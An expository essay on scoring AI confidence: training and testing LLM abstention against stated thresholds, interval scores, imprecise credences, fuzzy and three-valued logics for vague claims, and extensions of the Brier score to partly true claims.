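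### Training a model to know when to abstain

The derivation suggests two ways to train a model. A developer can put a threshold in each prompt and apply the matching penalty, or ask the model to state its confidence and average the reward over all thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems.

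Stating a threshold barely changed how often the model abstained. It declined too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where it should have answered all of them. The researchers attributed this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

Averaging over thresholds worked better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model's Brier score was 0.161. It would have scored 0.239 by always stating its accuracy, 39.5 percent, as its confidence. GPT-5 scored 0.208, barely better than the 0.218 it would have got by always stating its accuracy of 68 percent. The training did not reduce accuracy, since a model rewarded only for right answers got 36.1 percent of the problems right.

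The paper's headline measure takes the ratio of right to wrong answers over all thresholds, divides it by the ratio when the model answers everything, and takes the logarithm. The best-known figure, 0.806 against GPT-5's 0.207, comes from a version of the paper's small model that states a confidence for each step of its solution. The small model was better at judging its own answers. If the logarithm is natural, abstaining multiplied its ratio by 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2. But GPT-5 started from a much higher ratio and was still more reliable. With abstentions, it gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the small model.

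The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. In the paper's results, training reduced the model's calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.821 to 0.459. The abstract claims that this was on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that holds only for Gemini, whose error was 0.451, while Grok's was 0.307. The model was also right only 5.8 percent of the time, and its Brier score of 0.341 was far worse than the 0.055 it would have got by always stating a confidence of 0.058.

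### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a model to abstain more often as the stated penalty for wrong answers rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the penalty in the prompt up to 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds 0.99. Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, and telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

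They also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had decided whether to answer, using the model's stated confidence and the penalty. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the points by 1 plus the penalty so that scores could be compared across penalties. Abstaining every time scores 0.

| | Average confidence | Model decides | Program decides |
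|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The gap between the last two columns is the number of points the models lost by ignoring their own stated confidence. The program's scores are still negative because that confidence was too high. Well-calibrated confidence would have kept them at or above 0. Wang and colleagues caution that stated confidence may differ from a model's real credence. A model's decisions might therefore fit its real credence better than the comparison suggests, but it would still lose points.

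Later results for leading models are somewhat better. In a 2026 case study, Moon, Kalai and colleagues found that four of them did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a system that always abstains.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the instruction, the higher threshold also made the models abstain less.

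One version gave inconsistent decisions on 40 percent of the questions, for example by declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one, which no fixed credence could justify. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

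Training on stated thresholds gave mixed results here too. A model that Moon trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at the more lenient 0.3. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1 percent to over 90 percent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims that a newer method teaches models to adapt to the threshold they are given.

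For now, the safer design is to have the model state a confidence and a separate program compare it with the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never make the system answer more questions. In Moon's test, using confidences recalibrated on the same kind of questions, the program answered 46 percent of them at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. But its decisions still depend on the quality of the confidences. When Moon recalibrated them on one question set, TriviaQA, and used them on another, PopQA, the program did worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

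### Ranges for quantities

Instead of declining to answer, a system can give a range. A range for a quantity, such as "the drug cuts admissions by 35 to 55 percent," is fairly simple to score because a trial will eventually measure a figure inside or outside it.

The statistician Robert Winkler's interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the truth, and lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the truth 80 percent of the time, the penalty is 10 times the distance between the truth and the nearest end of the range. The range from 35 to 55 percent scores 20 if the real cut is 40 percent, and 20 + 50 = 70 if it is 60 percent.

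Raising the upper end by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, and it removes ten points from the penalty for missing whenever the truth lies above the range. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the chance that the truth lies above the range falls to one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10 percent chance on each side and, by the system's own estimate, an 80 percent chance that the truth lies inside.

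### Ranges for credences

"The drug is between 40 and 70 percent likely to work" gives a different kind of range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Its defenders say that thin evidence does not justify an exact number. A system with no information about a drug might give 0.1 to 0.9, and one with data from twenty conflicting trials might give 0.48 to 0.52, where both might otherwise have given 0.5. (Belief functions, which leave some credence uncommitted, serve a similar purpose.) But the claim that the drug works will turn out either true (1) or false (0), so the truth will never fall inside a range such as 0.4 to 0.7.

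Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued score can be strictly proper for imprecise credences. A single claim and the Brier score are enough to show the main idea. An exact credence q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. On a graph with one penalty on each axis, the exact credences form a curve that bends towards the point where both penalties are zero. A range also receives one penalty in each case, so it is a point on this graph whatever rule the scorer chooses for ranges.

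If the range's point lies on or above the curve, some exact credence has a penalty that is no higher whether the claim is true or false, so the system gains nothing by reporting the range. This happens if the scorer averages the Brier score over the range. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 then gets a penalty of 0.21 if the claim is true and 0.31 if it is false, while an exact credence of 0.55 gets 0.2025 and 0.3025.

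If the point lies below the curve, a system with certain exact credences will expect a lower penalty from reporting the range than from reporting its credence honestly. For example, a lenient scorer might grade a range by whichever end is closer to the truth. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 then gets a penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.16 if it is false, so a system with an exact credence of 0.5 does better to report the range than to report 0.5, which gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. It would do better still to report "between 0 and 100 percent", which always gets a penalty of 0.

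The same dilemma arises for any continuous, strictly proper score for exact credences. The crucial condition is that each penalty must be a single real number. Exact credences then cover every worthwhile trade-off between the penalty if the claim is true and the penalty if it is false, so a range is never the uniquely best answer.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, rejects the condition that accuracy must be measurable by one number. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that a score can be strictly proper if it consists of several numbers ranked by priority, with later numbers used only to break ties on the earlier ones. Their result also requires a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected score over the credences in the range.

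In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) keep the score as a single number but give up strictness. A system can then answer with a range, but it can also report something other than its real credence without scoring worse.

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) argues that, given plausible constraints on how to measure accuracy, a concern for accuracy alone cannot make imprecise credences rationally required, and it is hard to see how it could even make them permissible. If thin evidence makes them rational, it must be for some reason other than accuracy.

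In the threshold game, a system whose credence runs from 0.4 to 0.7 should answer at a threshold of 0.3 and decline at 0.8, but its range doesn't determine what it should do at 0.55. It must still either answer or decline, and a scorer could treat the threshold at which it switches as its exact credence. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that the system's choices at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 are arbitrary and reveal no belief.

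Scorers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about a measurable quantity instead. If a system says that between 40 and 70 percent of patients will improve, a trial can measure the percentage, so the interval score applies, and a wide range is an honest way to express limited evidence. A one-off event, such as whether a regulator will approve the drug this year, has no such frequency to measure. The scorer can ask for an exact credence and a separate rating of the evidence, but a proper scoring rule can grade only the credence.

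## Degrees of truth in many-valued logic

Proper scoring rules compare a credence with a truth value of 1 or 0, but a borderline claim, such as "a brief fainting spell is a serious side effect", seems to have neither value. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) gives the example of Patchy, a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a man 1.8 metres in height as neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

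In classical logic, every claim is either true or false. A row of swatches that runs gradually from red to orange must then contain two neighbours that look the same, although "this is red" is true of one and false of the other. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that an accurate theory of vagueness needs values between true and false. Fermüller (2010), in a review of the same title, explains the principle behind this view. If two things are very similar in the ways that matter for a vague word, applying the word to one must be very nearly as true as applying it to the other. A theory with only two values cannot satisfy this principle, because somewhere in the row the claim has to jump from true to false. Fermüller concedes that the principle may seem question-begging to anyone who doubts that truth comes in degrees.

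### A third status

The smallest change to classical logic is to add one status between true and false. In the strong Kleene tables, introduced by the logician Stephen Kleene, "not" swaps true and false and leaves the middle status unchanged. "And" takes the lower status of its two parts, and "or" takes the higher.

| Status of the two parts | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| True, true | True | True |
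| True, middle | Middle | True |
| True, false | False | True |
| Middle, middle | Middle | Middle |
| Middle, false | False | Middle |
| False, false | False | False |

If "Patchy is red" has the middle status, so do "Patchy is not red", "Patchy is red or not red" and "Patchy is red and not red".

The truth tables don't specify what the middle status means. Williams describes three readings and matches each with the credence that someone who knew all the facts should have in a claim with that status. If true claims are given the value 1, false claims 0, and middle claims that credence, an argument is valid when its conclusion can never have a lower value than its premise.

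| Reading of the middle status | Logic | Value | Is "A or not A" always true? | Does "A and not A" entail everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | Kleene logic (K3) | 0 | No | Yes |
| Both true and false | LP | 1 | Yes | No |
| Half true | Symmetric logic | 0.5 | No | No |

In Kleene logic a contradiction always has value 0, so no conclusion can have a lower value, and every conclusion follows from the contradiction. In LP, the "logic of paradox", a contradiction does not entail every conclusion. Its supporters are thinking of sentences such as "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't true and untrue if it is.

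Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, calls the middle status "borderline" to avoid confusion with "unknown". Kleene himself suggested reading it as "unknown", but that reading gives wrong results. If a coin has landed under a cup, nobody knows whether it landed heads, but everybody knows that it either did or did not. The Kleene table would still make "heads or not heads" unknown. A fact-checking system that used these tables to combine "not enough evidence" labels would make the same mistake.

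### Three rules for "and"

With a single middle status, a swatch that is almost red gets the same status as one that is almost orange. Fuzzy logics therefore allow every number from 0 to 1 as a degree of truth. Like the Kleene tables, they are truth-functional: the values of the parts determine the value of the whole. Logicians have proposed many rules for "and", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fuzzy logic singles out three. If the parts have degrees x and y, the rules give the following values.

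| Logic | Value of "A and B" | Parts at 0.8 and 0.4 | Both parts at 0.8 | Ten parts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | the smaller of x and y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | x × y | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

All three rules match classical logic when every part is 1 or 0. None of them averages the parts, which would give 0.6 in the first example. Their results differ widely for long conjunctions. If a drug summary makes ten claims, each true to degree 0.9, the whole summary is true to degree 0.9 under the minimum rule and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

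Allowing a conjunction to be less true than any of its parts helps with an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A man of 200 cm is tall. If a man is tall, a man one millimetre shorter is also tall. After 500 steps, it follows that a man of 150 cm is tall. Suppose that the degree of "tall" falls evenly from 1 at 200 cm to 0 at 150 cm. In Łukasiewicz logic, each of the 500 "if" claims is then true to degree 0.998, which explains why people accept them. But each step can lose 0.002, and 500 such losses can bring the conclusion down to 0. If the "if" claims had the same degree under the minimum rule, the conclusion would have to be at least 0.998 true, and the puzzle would remain.

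### Why probability works differently

Probabilities also run from 0 to 1, but probability is not truth-functional. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients on a drug breathe more easily and 40 sleep better. For a patient picked at random, the two claims have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The probability that both are true depends on how many patients are in both groups. It is 0.4 if everyone who sleeps better also breathes more easily, and 0.32 if the two effects are independent. It can't be below 0.2, because 80 and 40 add up to 120, so at least 20 patients must be in both groups. The overlap can be any number of patients from 20 to 40.

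The three fuzzy rules therefore match three special cases of probability: the greatest possible overlap, independence and the least possible overlap. No single rule covers all three. For example, when a fair coin is tossed, "heads" and "not heads" each have probability 0.5, but "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 while "heads and not heads" has probability 0.

*Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics* (Gaines, 1978) derives probability logic and fuzzy logic from one basic logic. Adding the law that "A or not A" is always true gives probability logic. Adding truth-functionality, the rule that a compound claim's value depends only on the values of its parts, gives fuzzy logic. How a program should combine two numbers therefore depends on whether they are degrees of truth or credences. Combining credences also requires information about how the claims are related.

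### The contradiction objection

Truth-functionality makes degrees of truth easy to calculate, but it is also the source of the main objection to them. The objection has four premises:

1. Patchy is halfway between red and orange, so "Patchy is red" is true to degree 0.5.
2. "Not" subtracts a degree from 1, so "Patchy is not red" is also true to degree 0.5.
3. "And" takes the smaller value, so "Patchy is red and Patchy is not red" is true to degree 0.5.
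4. That last sentence contradicts itself, so it is plainly false and its degree should be 0.

These cannot all be right, and degree theorists differ about which to give up.

Some reject the fourth premise, and their view has limited experimental support. Lawry describes a study by the philosopher David Ripley, who showed people a circle and a square at various distances and asked how far they agreed that "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". People seemed more willing to agree in borderline cases, though Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive. Agreement is also weak evidence that the sentence is half true, because people often say "it is and it isn't" to mean that something is borderline, or that it is near in one sense and not in another.

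Another option is to reject the second premise. The standard "not" of minimum and product logic gives 0 to the negation of any claim that is true to a degree above 0, so the contradiction gets 0. But then "Patchy is not red" is completely false and "it is not the case that Patchy is not red" is completely true, which is hard to accept when Patchy is a swatch halfway between red and orange.

The third premise fails under the Łukasiewicz rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the rule gives 0 for every pair of half-true claims. If "Tek is tall" is also true to degree 0.5, then "Patchy is red and Tek is tall" is completely false, although Tek's height has nothing to do with the colour of a swatch. The critic wants 0 for "Patchy is red and Patchy is not red", but "Patchy is red and Patchy is red" should surely have degree 0.5. The parts have degree 0.5 in both sentences, so no truth-functional rule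 can give both answers.

Fuzzy logicians can reply that "and" has more than one meaning. Fermüller notes that they treat different rules as models of different uses of the word in ordinary language. This may explain why people have conflicting intuitions about contradictions, but someone then has to decide which "and" a speaker meant before calculating anything.

Smith replies to the related complaint that degrees of truth force people to give up classical logic. Under the minimum rule, a contradiction can never be more than 0.5 true, and "A or not A" can never be less than 0.5 true. If an argument counts as valid when it never leads from premises above 0.5 to a conclusion below 0.5, then every argument that is classically valid because of "and", "or" and "not" remains valid. Fermüller accepts that Smith can recover classical logic this way, but points out that the result no longer matches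 classical logic once the language includes the Łukasiewicz "if". Smith's reply also still allows a contradiction to be 0.5 true, so it reduces the problem without removing it.

"Or" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a man is a borderline case of both "tall" and "of average height", each true of him to degree 0.5. Nobody could sincerely assert either description, but "he is tall or of average height" seems safe to assert. If "or" takes the larger of the two degrees, that sentence is true only to degree 0.5.

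### Two rivals that keep contradictions false

Supervaluationism avoids both problems by giving up truth-functionality. A sharpening is a way of making a vague word precise, such as a rule that everything up to a certain shade counts as red. It is admissible if it classifies the clear cases correctly. A claim is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise has no truth value. "Patchy is red" has no truth value because it is true on some admissible sharpenings and false on others. "Patchy is red and not red" is false on all of them, so it is false. "The man is tall or of average height" is true on every sharpening that starts "tall" where "of average height" stops, so it is true.

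The drawback is that an "or" claim can be true when neither half is true. Someone who was certain that Patchy is a borderline case could then have credence 1 in "Patchy is red or not red" and credence 0 in each half. Williams notes that such credences are belief functions, which do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Supervaluationists must also accept "there is a day on which a person stops being a child", because every sharpening picks some day, even though they deny that there is really any such day.

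Epistemicism about vagueness keeps classical logic, so there is a last red swatch in the row even though nobody can find it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. To know that a swatch is red, a person must be in no danger of being wrong about swatches that look just like it, and that condition fails at the boundary. On this view, the contradiction is false, and credence in it should be 0. Many philosophers find it incredible that people's loose use of "red" could fix an exact boundary. Smith adds that nobody can even seriously guess that baldness begins at the 400th hair.

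Epistemicism also has difficulty explaining confidence. Stephen Schiffer considers Ned, who is borderline old and borderline bald. If these were two independent unknowns with credence 0.5 each, the credence in "Ned is old and bald" would be 0.25. Schiffer thinks people should be as confident in the conjunction as in either part, which is similar to the minimum rule. But adding "and has an even number of hairs" should lower their confidence, because that is an ordinary unknown. If Schiffer is right, confidence follows different rules for vagueness and ignorance, even within one sentence.

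### What 0.6 tells a listener

Suppose a witness to a robbery tells a police officer that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6. Lawry uses this case to explain the operational objection, that it is unclear what the officer can infer from the number. Degrees of truth lack the betting test that the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave for credences, in which a credence of 0.6 means that 60 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

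Bayesians, who use probability to represent degrees of belief, pressed the objection when researchers in artificial intelligence began using fuzzy logic in their programs. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that probability could do anything the alternatives could, and do it better. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, called the alternatives unnecessary. He held that vagueness is uncertainty about what a word means, so the witness is 0.6 sure that the suspect fits the definition of "short". Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, replied in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* that probability theory was not expressive enough to describe fuzzy events.

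Cheeseman's approach does give the number a meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* draws a curve for "tall" by treating the boundary as a random height with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The value for a man is the chance that his height is above the boundary. For a man of about 181.3 cm, that chance is 0.6. A listener who knew the curve could work out the man's height from the number.

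One answer from fuzzy logicians treats a claim's degree of truth as the share of people who accept it. With no further conditions, these shares behave like probabilities. But suppose people differ only in how sceptical they are, so that anyone who accepts the more doubtful of two claims also accepts the other. If 80 percent accept one claim and 40 percent accept the other, then 40 percent accept both, as under the minimum rule.

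The logician Robin Giles proposed a betting game that comes closer to meeting de Finetti's standard. Each basic claim has a test that may give different results when repeated, such as asking a passer-by whether Patchy is red. A speaker who asserts the claim pays an opponent a dollar if the test fails, so a degree of truth of 0.6 means an expected loss of 40 cents. If the speaker asserts "A and B", the opponent picks which part the speaker must defend. If A has degree 0.8 and B has degree 0.4, the opponent picks B, so the expected loss is 60 cents and "A and B" has degree 0.4.

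The game also clarifies the dispute about contradictions. Someone who asserts "Patchy is red and not red" has to defend only one half, at an expected loss of 50 cents, so the value is 0.5. If the speaker had to either defend both halves or concede for a dollar, the expected loss would be a dollar and the value would be 0. This version of "and" follows the Łukasiewicz rule. With parts at 0.8 and 0.4, the expected loss is 20 + 60 = 80 cents, so the value is 0.2.

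Lawry combines probability with the Kleene tables. He defines a claim's degree of truth as the midpoint between the probability that it is absolutely true and the probability that it is not absolutely false. For example, a witness who knows the suspect's height might think there is a 20 percent chance that "the suspect is short" is absolutely true and an 80 percent chance that it is borderline. The two probabilities are then 0.2 and 1, so the claim's degree of truth is 0.6. Lawry proves that these midpoints follow the minimum rule when the only uncertainty is about how vague the language is.

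Degrees of truth can have several precise meanings, so the operational objection does not show that they are meaningless. It does show that 0.6 alone is not enough, because a system could give the same number for a borderline height seen clearly or a definite height seen badly. An AI system that calls a claim "true to degree 0.6" should also say what the number measures. If it measures the share of competent speakers who would accept the claim, a scorer can ask a hundred of them. Without some such convention, the scorer has nothing to check the number against.

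## Scoring confidence in a claim that is partly true

Suppose a test designer adopts a convention for borderline claims under which "a brief fainting spell is a serious side effect" is true to degree 0.5, and an AI system reports a credence of 0.5 in that claim. So far, the Brier score has compared credences only with truth values of 1 or 0, so the designer has to decide what number to compare this credence with.

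### The ideal credence

Williams proposes scoring a credence against the credence that someone who knew all the facts should have. For ordinary claims, that second credence is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, which Williams thinks is what justifies writing truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. A scoring rule can compare the two credences because both are numbers, which truth itself is not.

For a claim with a middle status, this ideal credence is 0, 1 or 0.5, depending on whether the designer reads the status as neither true nor false, both, or half true. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, accepts that there is some flexibility here. The choice makes a large difference to the Brier score:

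| Report | Ideal credence 0 | Ideal credence 1 | Ideal credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A report of 0.5 gets a perfect score if the claim is read as half true. On the other two readings, it gets the same score as a blind guess about an ordinary claim.

Some philosophers deny that there is an ideal credence for claims with a middle status between true and false. Tim Maudlin, whom Williams discusses, uses Kleene's three-valued logic for paradoxical sentences but holds that the middle status gives no guidance about what to believe or assert. A scorer who agrees with Maudlin has no ideal credence to compare with a system's reported confidence and should leave claims with this status out of the test.

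### Accuracy dominance

The ideal credences also determine which credences are rational to hold together. The argument for this comes from *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998), which aims to show that credences should obey the laws of probability without appealing to betting. Joyce argues that it is irrational to hold one set of credences if another is sure to be closer to the truth.

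Joyce gives the example of a person who reports 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation. These add up to 0.8, although the laws of probability require 1. The person's average Brier score is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.09 or 0.49, which is better by 0.01 either way. Philosophers say that the second pair accuracy-dominates the first.

A graph shows why this works, with the credence in the claim on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The point (1, 0) represents the claim being true, and (0, 1) represents it being false. Pairs of credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between these two points. The average Brier score is half the squared distance from the reported pair to the point that matches the truth. Moving from (0.6, 0.2) to the nearest point on the line, (0.7, 0.3), shortens the distance to both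 points. From a pair already on the line, any move increases the distance to at least one of them.

In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objects that two of the axioms Joyce uses to define a measure of accuracy are implausible, and that the argument fails without them. Later versions of the argument rely on different assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the result holds for every continuous, strictly proper score.

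Another objection, from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, concerns evidence. Suppose someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate however the coin lands, but the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in heads, not 0.55. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit the evidence, but if the coin lands tails their average Brier score is 0.49, which is worse than the original pair's 0.325. Every pair that dominates the original has a credence in heads other than 0.7. Dominance can therefore reveal a fault in a set of credences without showing how to fix it.

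### Averages of the possible truths

Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, extends Joyce's argument to claims that may be neither simply true nor simply false. Whatever the possible ideal credences are, he shows, a rational person's credences must be a weighted average of them, with weights that add up to 1. For a claim and its negation, a middle status adds one more point to the graph:

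| Meaning of the middle status | Ideal credences in the claim and its negation | Sum of rational credences |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | (0, 0) | 1 or less |
| Both true and false | (1, 1) | 1 or more |
| Half true | (0.5, 0.5) | Exactly 1 |

If a claim can be neither true nor false, it is rational to have a credence of 0.6 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation. These credences suit someone who thinks the claim has a 0.6 chance of being true, a 0.2 chance of being false and a 0.2 chance of being neither. The pair (0.7, 0.3) no longer dominates them, because its average score is worse if the claim is neither (0.29, compared with 0.20).

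If the middle status means half true, the extra point lies on the old line, so credences of 0.6 and 0.2 are as irrational as before. But under the minimum rule for "and", a contradiction can be half true, so a rational credence in it can now be as high as 0.5.

One law of probability still holds in many of these logics: the credences in "A and B" and "A or B" add up to the same total as the credences in A and in B. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions*, notes that degrees of truth have this property under the minimum, product and Łukasiewicz rules. Rational credences have it too, because they are averages of degrees of truth and averaging preserves it. Supervaluationism is an exception, because under it an "or" claim can be true when neither half is.

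### The parallel argument from betting

Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, similarly extends an older argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable given a person's credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bet on a claim pays £1 if the claim is true, and someone treats their credence as the fair price. If their credence is 0.6 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation, they would sell a bet on the claim for 60p and a bet on its negation for 20p. They would receive 80p but have to pay out £1, because one of the two bets must win.

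In other logics, the result depends on what the bets pay when the claim has a middle status. If they pay nothing, the seller might keep the whole 80p, so a loss is no longer certain. If each pays 50p, the seller owes £1 in every case and is sure to lose. Williams explains that, in general, credences are safe from Dutch books exactly when they are weighted averages of the possible payouts.

The payouts and the ideal credences should therefore match. If a system has credence 0.5 in a claim because it knows the claim is half true, it will pay 50p for a £1 bet on that claim. It will lose this money to a bookmaker who pays nothing on half-true claims, even though its credence was perfectly accurate. Benchmark designers can create the same conflict by accident. If a benchmark marks half-true claims as false, training on it rewards a system for reporting 0 even when the system knows that a claim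 is half true.

When a claim is vague, people can't agree on who has won an ordinary bet on it. Smith therefore thinks it irrational to place such a bet on a borderline claim. He also describes a bet that pays in proportion to the claim's degree of truth, but Keefe calls it unworkable because nobody could settle the outcome. A benchmark avoids that problem if its answer key gives every claim a degree of truth, but the designer then has to justify the numbers.

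### Belief as expected degree of truth

When half-true claims have an ideal credence of 0.5, the weighted averages become what Smith calls expected degrees of truth. Suppose a drug's safety data are not yet out, and an AI system considers three possibilities for the worst event in the trial:

| Worst event | Probability | Degree of truth of "no serious side effects" |
|---|---|---|
| A mild rash | 0.5 | 1 |
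| A brief fainting spell | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Liver failure | 0.2 | 0 |

On Smith's view, the system's degree of belief that the drug has no serious side effects should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

This formula is attractive because it handles both uncertainty and vagueness. If only the rash and the liver failure were possible, the claim would be either true or false, and the system's degrees of belief would follow the laws of probability. If the data showed a fainting spell, no uncertainty would remain, so the degree of belief would be 0.5, and beliefs in compound claims would follow whatever rules govern degrees of truth.

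Williams derives the same formula within his own framework. Strangely, though, his rule for learning lets a system accept a claim as evidence without becoming fully confident in it, then gain confidence by learning it again. To update on a claim, the system multiplies the probability of each possibility by how true the claim would be in it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it learns that the drug has no serious side effects, the probabilities of the rash, the fainting spell and the liver failure become about 0.77, 0.23 and 0. Its credence in the claim rises only to 0.88. Learning the claim again raises it to 0.93, even though the repetition adds no information.

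This can't happen with ordinary claims, because their degrees of truth are 0 or 1, and multiplying by either number twice is the same as doing it once. Williams gives the extreme case of a system that is certain a claim is half true. Its credence stays at 0.5 when it learns the claim, so the claim is probabilistically independent of itself. He concludes that we need to be careful when using these conditional probabilities in theories of evidence.

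### Keefe's objection and the replies to it

Keefe objected to Smith's formula on the grounds that Bob and Cam, who both know Tek's height, can still differ in how strongly they believe that he is tall. A referee of Keefe's paper replied that this would also count against the standard theory of credence, which calculates expectations from objective truth values too. Keefe answers that on the standard theory, people can still differ in how likely they think each possibility is. Once Bob and Cam know every relevant fact, only one possibility is left, so Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief. A defender of Smith could insist that at least one of them is mistaken about how true the claim is, which is reasonable as an account of what they should believe but doesn't describe what they do believe.

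A second way to save the formula is to replace the actual degree of truth with each person's own estimate of it. Keefe says an adequate measure would need to include such judgements. Bob's degree of belief might then be 0.5 and Cam's 0.3. If the answer key gives "Tek is tall" a degree of truth of 0.4, both get a squared error of 0.01. This change gives up Smith's direct link between the meaning of "tall" and people's beliefs, but it suits a scorer, who needs reports that can be more or less accurate.

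Keefe also considers treating the formula as an idealisation that tells people what to believe. She objects that the resulting number would be a poor guide to action, because the right action depends on where the number came from. In a case she adapts from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, someone who wants coffee does not want a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, but might gladly accept a cup that had an even chance of being coffee. The claim "this is coffee" could have an expected degree of truth of 0.5 for either drink.

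These objections matter less to someone who only wants to grade reports. A scorer can ask for the expected degree of truth and reward the system for giving it honestly, even if human beliefs do not work that way.

### Two extensions of the Brier score

Let v be the claim's degree of truth and q the number that the system reports. The simplest extension of the Brier score, which can be called the distance version, is

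(q − v)².

A second extension, the mixture version, averages the scores the report would get if the claim were true and if it were false, giving them weights of v and 1 − v:

v(1 − q)² + (1 − v)q².

If v is the share of human judges who call the claim true, this is the average Brier score against their individual verdicts. Multiplying it out gives q² − 2vq + v, which is the same as

(q − v)² + v(1 − v).

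The two versions create the same incentive because they differ only by v(1 − v), which the system's report cannot change. If the system is unsure of v and expects it to be m on average, its expected score is (q − m)² plus the variance of v in the distance version, and (q − m)² plus m(1 − m) in the mixture version, so the best report is m in both. For the drug with unpublished safety data, the best report is 0.65, and its expected score is about 0.15 in the distance version and 0.23 in the mixture version.

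The two versions give the same score when a claim is entirely true or entirely false, but differ by 0.25 when it is half true. A perfect report on a half-true claim therefore scores 0 in the distance version and 0.25 in the mixture version. This doesn't affect comparisons within one test set, because the same amount is added to every system's score, but it can badly distort comparisons between test sets.

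Suppose one set contains equal numbers of true and false claims. In another set, 40 percent of the claims are half true, 30 percent are true and 30 percent are false. The table gives the average scores of three systems.

| System's reports | Distance, clear set | Distance, mixed set | Mixture, clear set | Mixture, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact degree of truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 for truths, 0.5 for half-truths, 0.25 for falsehoods | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
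| 0.5 for everything | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the mixture version, a system that is perfect on the mixed set appears worse than an underconfident system on the clear set. The distance version avoids that error, but a system that always reports 0.5 seems to do much better on the mixed set, because 0.5 happens to be exactly right for half-true claims.

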